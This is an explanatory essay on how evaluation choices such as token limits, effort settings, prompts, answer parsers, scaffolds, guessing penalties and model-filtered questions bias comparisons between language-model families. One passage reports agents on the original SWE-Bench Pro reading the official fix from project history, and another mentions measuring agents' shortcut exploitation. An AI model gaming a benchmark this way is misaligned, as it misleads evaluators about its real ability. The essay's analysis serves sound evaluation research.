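A token limit caps how much text a model may produce, usually including its reasoning. A reply cut off at the limit normally counts as wrong. Suppose two models can each solve 90 of 100 problems, but one needs about 500 tokens per problem and the other about 3,000. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, the first scores about 90% and the second close to zero.

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested two Llama models, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b at seven limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens. The table shows the highest-scoring model at four of the limits, with its accuracy (%):

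| Limit (tokens) | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | Llama 70B (62.4) | Llama 70B (21.3) | Llama 8B (7.1) |
| 512 | gpt-oss (79.2) | Llama 70B (49.4) | Llama 8B (21.2) |
| 1,024 | gpt-oss (92.3) | Llama 70B (63.3) | Llama 70B (40.9) |
| 4,096 | gpt-oss (94.9) | gpt-oss (70.8) | gpt-oss (51.0) |

On GSM8K, the curves for gpt-oss and the larger Llama model crossed between 256 and 512 tokens. On the other two benchmarks they crossed above 1,024 tokens, but gpt-oss's final leads were not statistically significant. The smaller Llama model's early lead on GPQA means little, because guessing among four options would have scored 25%.

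The token limit affected Qwen most. Qwen scored 7.7% on GSM8K at 256 tokens and 91.5% at 4,096, passing the larger Llama model between 512 and 1,024. On GPQA, even the highest limit cut Qwen off on 59.7% of the questions, compared with 0.5% for the larger Llama. When the researchers counted only the MATH-500 problems that all four models had finished, Qwen replaced gpt-oss in first place. That comparison is also biased, because it leaves out the problems on which Qwen reasoned longest, which were probably hard for it.

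Guedes de Souza and Panisson also found 1,193 cases in which a model finished its reply at both a low and a higher limit but was right only at the low one. They attribute these to "overthinking", but differences between runs or hosting services seem a more likely explanation. The limit only cuts off the text, and the models always chose the most probable next token, so a finished reply should have been the same at both limits. The smaller Llama model, which ran on three different services, accounted for 712 of the cases.

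A limit of 4,096 tokens is low for current models, but higher limits can have the same effect. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) applied limits of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to the answers of six reasoning models. Models that normally reasoned briefly tended to lose less accuracy. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash used 30,000 to 61,000 tokens reasoning on a single call at high effort and reached its 64,000-token limit before finishing its answer. At medium effort, it outperformed both rival models at high effort.

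An evaluator can check for this problem by raising the limit until the scores stop changing. In one experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens corrected 197 of 512 answers and made no correct answers wrong. In another, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens changed fewer than 1% of 1,319 answers. The right limit differs between models, so the evaluator has to check each one.

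### Effort settings with the same name

Most developers now let users choose how much effort a model puts into reasoning. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same label can refer to different mechanisms. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow an effort keyword in the prompt, Qwen 3 enforces a budget by interrupting the reasoning, and the developer of Kimi K3 penalised the model in training for exceeding a budget set for each problem.

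The available reasoning settings also differ between models. GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 offer settings from none to extra high and then max, Kimi K3 has only low, high and max, and DeepSeek uses a numerical scale. According to *Exstill* (2026), raising DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's setting from 25 to 100 increased its average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many tokens.

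Sun and colleagues tested eight models at each of their main settings, with up to 128,000 tokens per reply on the question-and-answer benchmarks. These are the accuracies (%) of two of them on AIME 2026 and GPQA Diamond:

| Effort | AIME: GPT-5.6 Terra | AIME: Claude Sonnet 5 | GPQA: GPT-5.6 Terra | GPQA: Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 79.7 | 72.6 | 81.8 |
| Low | 89.7 | 72.3 | 86.1 | 78.8 |
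| Medium | 91.3 | 86.3 | 87.9 | 84.6 |
| High | 92.3 | 96.7 | 89.0 | 88.8 |
| Extra high | 97.0 | 97.3 | 89.8 | 90.0 |

The AIME curves cross twice, first between no effort and low effort and again between medium and high. The first crossing is too large to be noise, but the second could be noise because AIME has only 30 problems. On GPQA, the second crossing comes between high and extra high, where the two models are nearly tied. The "none" setting evidently means something different for each model. Claude did better on AIME with its thinking turned off than at low effort, perhaps because it worked through the problems in its visible answer.

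Default reasoning effort differs between models, so leaving the setting alone does not make a comparison equal. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, found that GPT-5.6 models default to medium effort, while the documentation for Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 gives high as the default. In Sun and colleagues' AIME figures, Terra leads Sonnet 5 by 5.0 points if both use medium, but trails by 5.4 if each uses its default. When Moon ran both models at their defaults on the same 30 problems, Terra scored higher, 93.3% to 91.3%, so the sample is too small to settle which model is better. Defaults also vary by product and date. *Skill Roulette* (2026) reports that on 10 October 2026 the developers' own coding tools defaulted to medium for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and low for GPT-6.1 Sol.

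Comparing models at their top settings raises a similar problem. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol beat Kimi K3 on GPQA by 92.3% to 91.5%. At the highest settings tested, Kimi led by 94.3% to 93.1%, but Sun and colleagues left out Sol's max setting because of its price.

More effort can also change what a model does, and so magnify a flaw in the test. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems, agents could find the official fix in the project's history. Sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high. At extra high, Claude Sonnet 5 solved slightly more tasks than Sol (79.5% to 77.3%). After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol led by 59.1% to 50.0%, a difference of only four tasks out of 44.

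On some tests the reasoning setting hardly matters. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) ranks GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 in the same order whether all three run at high effort or each runs at its best setting. In *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (2026), which tests knowledge of smells, extra reasoning added no more than about two points to any model's score.

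### Wording, option order and examples

Small changes to a multiple-choice prompt can also change how models rank. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, tested 11 models on MMLU and found that some moved by as many as eight places. When they replaced the letters A to D with rare symbols, or showed the model one option at a time, Yi-6B fell from third place to seventh or eighth.

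A more extreme test put the correct answer in the same position for every question. Llama 2 7B, which had come last with 41.8%, scored 66.4% when the answer was always A, the highest score of any model. When the answer was always D, it scored 23.4%. The model tended to choose A regardless of the question. No sensible benchmark would use such an answer key, but even a slightly uneven key can raise or lower the score of a model that strongly prefers one position.

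Other changes barely affected the ranking. Alzahrani and colleagues found little difference when they removed the subject's name from the instructions or replaced "Answer:" with "Correct Answer:". Solved examples from the wrong subject didn't drastically change the ranking either.

In *Measured or Real?* (October 2026), Li and Ni separated the effects of wording and option order from that of solved examples. They tested 15 small open models from the Qwen, SmolLM2, Falcon3 and Llama 3.2 families, with 135 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model answered every question under 32 conditions, which combined four wordings, four option orders, and either no solved examples or two. All 15 models took ARC-Easy, a test of school science, and 11 of them also took HellaSwag, MMLU and OpenBookQA.

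For each pair of models, Li and Ni averaged the results over the 16 combinations of wording and order, once without examples and once with them. They named a winner only if the same model was clearly ahead both times. Of 270 pairs across the four benchmarks, 221 had a consistent winner, 33 were unclear and 16 reversed.

Llama-3.2-3B was involved in 15 of the 16 reversals. On ARC-Easy, it beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points without examples in the prompt but lost by 16.6 points with two examples. Llama's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 67.7% when the examples were included. Averaging the two conditions would put Qwen ahead by 6.4 points and hide the reversal.

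The cause was how the prompt presented the examples. Li and Ni had put them in the same message as the question. When they presented the examples as earlier turns in a conversation instead, Llama's accuracy rose from 67% to 89% (with the options in their original order). An evaluator who used only the first layout could have wrongly concluded that the model was poor at science or unable to learn from examples.

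Wording mattered much less once the researchers averaged over several versions. When they tried four new wordings, written after the main analysis, only one of the 93 pairs with consistent results on ARC-Easy reversed. Using a single prompt is riskier, since five of those pairs changed order under at least one combination of wording and option order.

The study gives a good estimate of how often such reversals happen among small models on multiple-choice tests. It provides weaker evidence about model families, because nearly all the reversals came from a single Llama model and the layout check covered only four models and one benchmark. Larger models may handle the two layouts equally well.

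### How software reads the answer

An evaluation harness has to find the answer in a model's reply before grading it. Many harnesses search for a fixed pattern, such as the words "The final answer is", and take whatever follows. A model that solves the problem but ends its reply differently gets no credit.

In the discussion *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, the Open LLM Leaderboard's staff explained that the model's maths score was far below its base model's because they didn't count correct answers that departed from the expected phrase. They added in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly* that Llama 3.1's instruction-tuned models had the same problem. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* describes how Hugging Face, the leaderboard's operator, later replaced the answer parser and updated the rankings.

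Answer parsing can reverse the ranking of two model families. In a check reported in *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), pattern matching gave Gemma 3 27B 80% on MMLU and Qwen 3 32B 79%. Human markers also gave Gemma 80% but gave Qwen 85%, because Qwen had formatted some correct answers in ways the software did not recognise.

The rate of unreadable answers varies widely, both between and within model families. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a parser found no answer in 47.4% of the MMLU-Pro replies from a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, compared with 2.5% for a Falcon 3 model of the same size. Within the EuroLLM family, the rate was 69.9% for the smallest model and 3.0% for the largest. Some of the unreadable replies would have been wrong anyway, so these rates are upper limits on the marks lost.

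Looser marking can introduce errors too. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1. Under strict rules, the model failed 101 questions on Indian financial regulation. After a small language model reviewed most of these failures, only eight remained, which reversed the Llama model's rank. The reviewing model may have accepted some wrong answers.

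A parsing rule that looks harmless can still misread answers. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a parser for a multilingual maths test that treated every full stop as a decimal point and dropped the zeros after it. A German answer of "1.000", meaning one thousand, would become 1.

Whether a parsing failure is bias depends on the purpose of the test. If another program has to read the output, a model that ignores the required format is less useful. But a maths test should not penalise a correct solution for an unexpected layout. Evaluators can distinguish formatting errors from wrong answers by reporting the share of replies in the right format separately from the accuracy of the answers. Better parsing doesn't always change a ranking. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, the rankings by category stayed nearly the same after the researchers improved their parser.

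### Agents and their scaffolds

Besides a prompt, an agent needs a scaffold, the part of the harness that gives the model tools, runs its commands and controls which of its earlier steps the model can still see. Anthropic makes Claude Code, OpenAI makes Codex, and Alibaba's Qwen team makes Qwen Code. A developer can design a scaffold around how its own models tend to work and train them to use the scaffold's tools, so each model family may perform best with its developer's scaffold.

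An evaluation that runs each model family only in its own scaffold cannot separate the effects of the models from those of the scaffolds. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, ran three Claude models in Claude Code and three Qwen models in Qwen Code. Successful Qwen runs often changed more code than the reference solution did, while the larger Claude models matched the reference solution's scope more often. This difference could come from the models, the scaffolds or both.

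The scaffold can greatly affect a model's score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites SWE-Bench Pro scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. Anyone who compared the second score with a GPT model's score in the standard scaffold would credit Claude with 9.5 points that came from the change of scaffold.

This doesn't prove that Claude Code is tuned to Claude, because it might help every model. To find out, an evaluator needs four scores, for a Claude model and a GPT model in each of two scaffolds. The advantage that comes from matching a model with its own developer's scaffold is

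(Claude in Claude Code − Claude in Codex) − (GPT in Claude Code − GPT in Codex)

If Claude and GPT both score nine points higher with Claude Code than with Codex, the matching advantage is zero and Claude Code is the better scaffold. If Claude scores nine points higher with Claude Code but GPT scores only two points higher, the matching advantage is seven points.

Some comparisons suggest that a good scaffold helps several model families. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of video game programming, each model in the scaffold comparison did best in Claude Code. This included GPT-5.6 Sol, which did worse in OpenAI's own Codex. *DAR* (2026), which tests reasoning about rules, found that three of four Qwen models did best on one numerical task with Claude Code.

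Other results show models changing rank, but the samples are small. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku in one scaffold, tied with Claude Sonnet in another and came last in a third, and its score varied by up to 26.7 points. But an identical rerun of one Sonnet test changed the score by 13.3 points, so chance may explain much of the change in rank.

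In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds that neither model's developer had made, so neither model had the advantage of running in its own developer's scaffold. On 50 tasks, Qwen 3.6 Plus led MiniMax M2.5 by 10 points in Goose and by four in both OpenCode and OpenHands. Most of the differences between scaffolds were within the margin of error. The difference in token use was much clearer, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens as Goose for each task solved.

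A neutral scaffold may still happen to suit one model family better. *BAITBENCH* (2026) moved GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from their own scaffolds to OpenCode and found no significant change in how often either exploited shortcuts, but it did not measure how well the agents performed.

### Three ways to set the conditions

An evaluator can test every model under identical conditions, treating the prompt, scaffold and token limit as part of the test rather than part of the model. This suits research on the effects of training and prevents a developer from gaining through a better prompt. Li and Ni showed the danger of unequal prompts by comparing each model with itself, giving each copy a different half of the wordings and option orders. On average across tests with and without examples, one copy appeared to beat the other in 18.7% of cases.

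Testing all models under identical conditions can still favour some families. The same token limit penalises a family that reasons at length, and the same effort label can mean different amounts of reasoning in different models. With one layout of the examples in the prompt, Llama-3.2-3B scored below models that it beat without examples. Evaluators who use identical conditions should test several prompts and set a token limit high enough for every model to finish.

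The second policy is to follow each developer's recommendations, which means testing a product made up of the model, its settings and often its scaffold. *Scientist World* (2026) explicitly describes the unit it compares as a model together with its scaffold. It runs Claude models in Claude Code and GPT models in Codex, using extra-high effort or the highest setting available. The results are useful to a customer who will buy the whole package, but they are weak evidence that one model is better than another. The policy also lets a developer raise its score by recommending more computation. Epoch similarly rewards extra computation by keeping each model's best result across reasoning settings.

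The third policy is to plot score against cost for each model at several settings. This treats effort as the user's choice and includes each model's token use and its developer's prices in the comparison. It can change which model looks better when scores are nearly tied. At extra-high effort, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra scored almost the same on AIME, but running all five settings cost Sun and colleagues $217 for Sonnet and $29 for Terra. In Moon's test of default settings, Terra got 93.3% of questions right at 2.3 cents per question, while Claude Fable 5 got them all right at 21.6 cents, so the better choice depends on the buyer.

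Cost curves have practical drawbacks. Prices change, scaffolds can greatly alter token use, and a cheap answer may still be slow. Testing many settings is also expensive. Sun and colleagues' study cost about $14,000, even though they used only 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and skipped the closed models' most expensive settings.

A curve is still the most informative of the three for comparing families because it shows whether the result depends on the budget. If one family's curve is higher throughout, no choice of budget will reverse the order. If the curves cross, the evaluator can report the budget at which they cross instead of naming one winner. A poor prompt or a faulty parser can still lower a family's score at every point on the curve.

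## Scoring guesses, abstentions and confidence

An evaluator also has to decide whether a wrong answer should score lower than an abstention. Right-or-wrong scoring gives both the same score, which favours models that guess. Deducting points for wrong answers can change which family ranks first, even if every model's answers stay the same.

### When a guess pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and an abstention earns 0. If a model's answer has a chance p of being right, answering earns an average of

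p − k(1 − p)

points. This is better than abstaining only if

p > k/(1 + k)

With no penalty for wrong answers, the threshold is zero, so even a wild guess is worth making. The threshold is 50% when the penalty k is 1, 75% when k is 3 and 90% when k is 9. Blind guesses on four-option questions score zero on average when k is 1/3.

Here are two imaginary models that have each taken the same 100 questions:

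| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with no penalty | Score when k is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65 | 35 | 0 | 65 | 30 |
| B | 60 | 2 | 38 | 60 | 58 |

A leads by five points on accuracy but trails by 28 when each wrong answer loses a point. B leads whenever the penalty k is above 5/33, or about 0.15. If the models gave the same answers to the 62 questions that B attempted, then A got 5 of the other 38 right, or 13%, so those guesses raise its score only if k is below about 0.15.

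The evaluator's aim determines which of the two rankings is biased. If the aim is to learn how far users can trust a model's answers, accuracy favours A because it ignores A's 35 errors. If the aim is to measure knowledge, the penalised score can mislead because it also depends on each model's tendency to abstain. But accuracy measures knowledge fairly only if both models have to answer every question, because B might also have got five of those 38 questions right if it had answered them.

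### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this kind of scoring is one reason models state falsehoods with confidence. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

Under right-or-wrong scoring, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. At least one answer has some chance of earning the point, and an abstention has none.

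Kalai and colleagues then checked how ten popular benchmarks treat abstentions. Nine, including all six in the second Open LLM Leaderboard, use right-or-wrong scoring and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades answers on a ten-point scale, but its grading instructions suggest that an abstention could score lower than a fair answer containing false claims.

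The paper concludes from this that a few specialised tests of false statements will not solve the problem. A model trained to admit uncertainty would still fall behind on most of the benchmarks that people look at, so the paper argues for changing how those benchmarks are scored. The proof shows which behaviour maximises a model's score. It does not show that the scoring has led developers to train models that guess. For that claim, the paper offers a plausible argument about incentives but no training experiment.

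The paper also shows that base models make errors on facts with no pattern behind them because they learn to imitate their training text. For instance, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models therefore have to learn when to abstain mostly in later training, where each developer makes its own choices. This helps to explain why families can differ so much in how often they guess.

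### The design of AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis built a test that penalises wrong answers. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Each question asks for a short, exact fact, such as the heating value of a type of coke to one decimal place. Models have no search or other tools. The prompt states that it is better to admit not knowing than to give a wrong answer, but it does not state the size of the penalty.

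OpenAI's GPT-5 generated the questions from published sources, and a Gemini model graded the answers as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of answers in those four groups, the three main measures are

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The net score is the penalised score with k equal to 1, and partial answers count the same as abstentions. A hallucination rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it failed to answer correctly, and abstained or gave a partial answer on the rest, not that half of all its answers were wrong. The rate also counts every error as a guess, although the model may have been sure of some of them.

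The penalty changed the ranking when the test was released. Grok 4 and GPT-5 (at high effort) had the highest accuracy, at 39%, and Claude 4.1 Opus had 36%. But GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, so it answered about 49% of all the questions wrongly and had a net score of about −10. Claude answered about 31% wrongly and came first with a net score of 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that a later version could use a penalty of 0.5.

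### Guessing by GPT, Claude and Gemini in late 2026

In October 2026 the company released version 1.1. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), it removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. The new version has 3,000 questions and contributes 15% of Artificial Analysis's overall index. These are the hallucination rates of five leading models:

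| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Max | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Max | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The two GPT figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The Claude figure, from late October, comes from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the Gemini rates come from its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard page.

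The effort labels differ, but Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) notes that high is that model's top setting. Effort may not affect the result much anyway. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at extra high on the earlier version of the test.

A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows a lot. Argon had the lowest rate on the leaderboard, but its net score was outside the top three, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly. In September, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but it is a very small model that presumably declined to answer almost everything it didn't know.

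The order of the leading models depends on the penalty. The leaderboard's top model for accuracy was Claude Fable 5.1 at max effort, with 68%, but its net score of 46 put it third. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with a net score of 54, and Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 48. The published figures are enough to work out how many questions each model got right and wrong, and so how the same answers would score under other penalties:

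| Model | Wrong (% of all questions) | Score when k is 0 (accuracy) | k = 0.5 | k = 1 (net score) | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 22 | 68 | 57 | 46 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 17 | 65 | 57 | 48 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 5 | 59 | 56 | 54 | 45 |

Fable leads Carbon by about nine points on accuracy but trails it by eight on the net score. At the milder penalty that Jackson and colleagues suggested, all three models are within about a point of each other, too close to rank given the rounding in the published figures. The last column is somewhat unfair to the Claude models, because they might have abstained more often if the prompt had stated the three-point penalty for wrong answers.

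GPT-6.2 Astra came out later, and Artificial Analysis ranked it second for accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. Astra's hallucination rate is 59%, so it would need an accuracy of about 71% to match Carbon's net score of 54.

Fable's higher accuracy also doesn't prove that it has more knowledge than Carbon. Carbon abstained or gave a partial answer on about 37% of the questions. If it had attempted all of those and got a quarter right, it would have matched Fable's 68%. A quarter may be too high for obscure facts without multiple-choice options, but the leaderboard can't settle this because Carbon was never required to guess. To compare knowledge alone, an evaluator would have to tell every model to answer every question.

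### How stable the differences are

How often a model guesses depends more on the release than on the model family. GPT-5.6 Sol had a hallucination rate of 92% at max effort, and its successor GPT-6 Astra had 51%, both on the older version of the test (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Astra's accuracy also rose by four points, so it guessed less without getting fewer answers right overall. The drop was larger for Google's models. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* gives a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, compared with 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, though the two took different versions of the test.

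Claude's rate seems to have changed less. The launch figures for Claude 4.1 Opus imply a rate of about 49%, close to the 50% for Opus 5.5 on the revised questions. In 2025 that was low enough for the penalty to lift Claude above GPT-5. By October 2026 the same penalty put the Claude models behind Gemini, mainly because Gemini had changed. The family that a penalty favours can therefore change over time, so an evaluator can't correct for guessing with a fixed adjustment for each family.

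These changes came after a prominent leaderboard began to penalise wrong answers, which is consistent with the argument about incentives. But they are weak evidence for it, because developers had other reasons to reduce false statements, including complaints from users.

### Expected calibration error

A penalised score depends on whether a model can tell which of its answers are doubtful and whether it then abstains. Calibration concerns only the first. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% chance of being right are right.

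HELM measured this with expected calibration error. The team sorted a model's answers by the probability the model had assigned to them and divided them into ten groups of equal size. In each group, it compared the average probability with the share of answers that were right. With N answers in total and n_b in group b, the formula is

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where confidence_b is the group's average probability. Zero is the best possible result. As a small example with two groups, suppose a model gives half its answers an average probability of 90% and gets 80% of them right, and gives the other half 60% and gets 55% right. Its calibration error is half of 10 points plus half of 5, or 7.5 points.

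A model can have a low calibration error without being accurate or cautious. One that picked at random among four options and gave each choice a probability of 25% would have a calibration error near zero. Model A from the first example could have given each of its 38 poor guesses a probability of 13%, which would be perfectly calibrated, and still have answered them all. The HELM team therefore also measured accuracy on only the tenth of answers with the highest probabilities, which is closer to measuring how a model would do if it abstained on the rest.

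Both measures require the probabilities. Anyone can get them from an open-weight model, but the developer of a closed model can withhold them, which excludes the model from the comparison. Long reasoning can also make the probabilities less informative. By the time a model writes "C", its reasoning has usually arrived at C, so the probability of that letter may be close to 100% however doubtful the reasoning was. Expected calibration error therefore suits the single-token answers of 2022 better than the answers most leading models give now.

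An evaluator can instead ask models to state their confidence in words or percentages, but the confidence a model reports may differ from the probabilities behind its answers. Kalai and colleagues suggest testing what they call behavioural calibration. The evaluator asks the same questions several times, each time stating a different confidence threshold, and checks whether the model abstains more as the threshold rises and whether the answers it still gives are right often enough. This test needs no access to probabilities, so it also works for closed models.

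### What later training does to calibration

Base models tend to be well calibrated because they are trained to assign high probability to the text that actually comes next. If a model were consistently overconfident, lowering its confidence across the board would improve its results, so training would move it in that direction.

Later training has other goals, so a model can earn its rewards in reinforcement learning without keeping its probabilities accurate. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and clearly less so afterwards.

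The charts cover only GPT-4, a model from 2023, so they show that such training can damage calibration but not that it always does. The same kind of training has reduced some false statements, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, so a family can become more truthful while its probabilities become a worse guide to which answers are right. A calibration ranking that mixes base models with finished assistants may therefore reflect differences in training stage more than differences between families.

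### Who should set the penalty

How much harm a mistake does depends on the task. When it announced the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that a model should never make up facts, but that attempts which might fail are useful in tasks such as writing new software features. A low k makes sense for such tasks because a programmer can run the code and discard it if it doesn't work, but someone who looks up a drug dose may have no such check.

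A user who knows how much a right answer helps and a wrong one hurts can work out k. Suppose a right answer saves a lawyer ten minutes, a wrong one wastes an hour, and an abstention does neither. Then k is 6, and the lawyer should want answers only when the model has at least an 86% chance of being right. At that penalty, Carbon's October answers would score about 31 and Fable's about −64. Fable would be the better choice for a quiz team that loses nothing by being wrong.

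The people who run a public leaderboard can't know how much harm a model's mistakes would do to each reader. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would match real harms but consider this impractical, because the harms vary with the problem, the application and the users. They think it matters more that the evaluator states the rule in the prompt. Their suggested prompt gives a confidence threshold t and the matching penalty of t/(1 − t), which is the earlier formula solved for k. Some Indian entrance exams and older versions of the American SAT similarly explained their penalty in the instructions. Once the rule is explicit, they argue, even an arbitrary or random threshold is fair, and one model could be the best at every threshold. If the threshold is hidden, models that abstain often and models that guess often each have an advantage under some penalties.

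By this standard, AA-Omniscience is only partly fair. Its prompt invites abstention, but a model that answers when it is 40% sure is arguably following the instructions, and it loses points on average for doing so. Some of the gap between Claude and Gemini may come from differences in how the two families apply the phrase "if you do not know the answer".

Stating the threshold has a drawback, because the test then also measures how well a model can act on a number in its instructions. A developer could gain an advantage by training its models on prompts with stated penalties, much as earlier models gained from practice with multiple choice.

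As with the weights in an index, the evaluator, not the models' developers, should choose k in advance and report the values of k at which the models' order changes. Publishing each model's counts of right, wrong, partial and missing answers also lets readers apply their own penalty. Fable 5.1 and Carbon swap places at a k of about 0.54, so a reader who wants an answer only when it is at least 35% likely to be right should prefer Carbon on this test.

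## Questions and grades produced by language models

Benchmark designers often use language models to write questions and grade answers, as with AA-Omniscience, and to reject questions that are too easy. In each of these roles, a model can raise or lower the scores of related models.

### Keeping only the questions a model fails

To build a harder test, designers often try each candidate question on a few existing models and keep it only if the models fail. Those models then score badly on the finished test, whatever their ability, and so do related models that make the same mistakes.

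Suppose model A, model B and A's sibling each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly. B agrees with A on 70 questions (both right or both wrong), and the sibling agrees with A on 90. Since A and B have the same total, the 30 questions on which they differ must split evenly, so B gets 15 of the questions that A fails. The sibling gets only five. If the designer keeps the 50 questions that A fails, the scores become:

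| Model | All 100 questions | The 50 that A fails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0% |
| A's sibling | 50% | 10% |
| B | 50% | 30% |

B now leads A's sibling by 20 points, although the two did equally well on the full pool. In general, if every model gets a share c of the pool right and a model agrees with A on a share g, its score on the filtered test is

(1 − g) / (2(1 − c))

so the models most like A lose the most. In practice A would score a little above zero, because a model's answers vary from run to run.

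Adding B to the filter would also reduce B's score to zero, and a third family would gain relative to both. A filter that uses several families therefore penalises all of them and still favours the families left out.

The penalty can also extend to successors of the models used to filter the questions. Suppose successors to A and B each get 80 of the original 100 questions right. If A's successor gets all 50 that A got right and 30 of the 50 that A got wrong, it scores 60% on the filtered test, which contains only the questions A got wrong. If B's successor gets 45 of the 50 that A got right and 35 of the others, it scores 70%.

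### The filters behind two well-known benchmarks

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter of this kind. Contributors tried each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before submitting it. They also tried questions without images on o1-mini and o1-preview. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed only if at most one model got it right. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions for expert review, and the public benchmark has 2,500.

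OpenAI made four of the six filter models for text questions, while Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI made none. The launch scores show no obvious penalty for the model families used in the filter. Grok 2 from xAI scored 3.0%, about the same as GPT-4o (2.7%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (4.1%). On text questions, OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest at 13.4%, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 (8.5%) and o1 (7.8%). But the models differ in ability, so these results are not enough to determine how much the filter lowered any model's score. A direct test would compare the same models on accepted and rejected questions. DIF analysis would be less useful, because the filter affects every question.

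A filter that keeps questions models fail also keeps questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. After two rounds of auditing, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with the key on 15.4% of the public questions.

OpenAI's SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, used a milder filter. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports that people wrote each question, looked at four answers from OpenAI models, and kept the question if at least one answer was wrong. For most of the work, all four answers came from versions of GPT-4.

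Wei and colleagues ran Claude models on the test to check whether the filter had made it hard only for GPT. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and GPT-4o got 38.2%, so the questions were hard for both, though GPT-4o's lead might have been larger without the filter. The gap also depends on how often each model declined to answer, since Claude left 35.0% of the questions unanswered and GPT-4o only 1.0%.

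### Earlier experiments with filtering

Several years earlier, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used much smaller models to measure how filtering questions with one model affects related models. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, they filtered four benchmarks of inference and common sense with each of 18 models in turn. For each model, they trained simple classifiers on its internal representations of the questions and removed the questions that these classifiers usually got right. They then ranked all 18 models on the remaining questions.

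Each ranked model and the counterpart used for filtering were fine-tuned separately from the same base model, so they were closely related but not identical. No model rose in the ranking when its counterpart did the filtering, and almost every model fell several places. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at or near the bottom.

Strong filters also made the rankings unstable. On one inference benchmark, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After the strongest filter, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. With scores so close together, a few questions could change a model's rank. Human annotators also disagreed most on the questions that remained.

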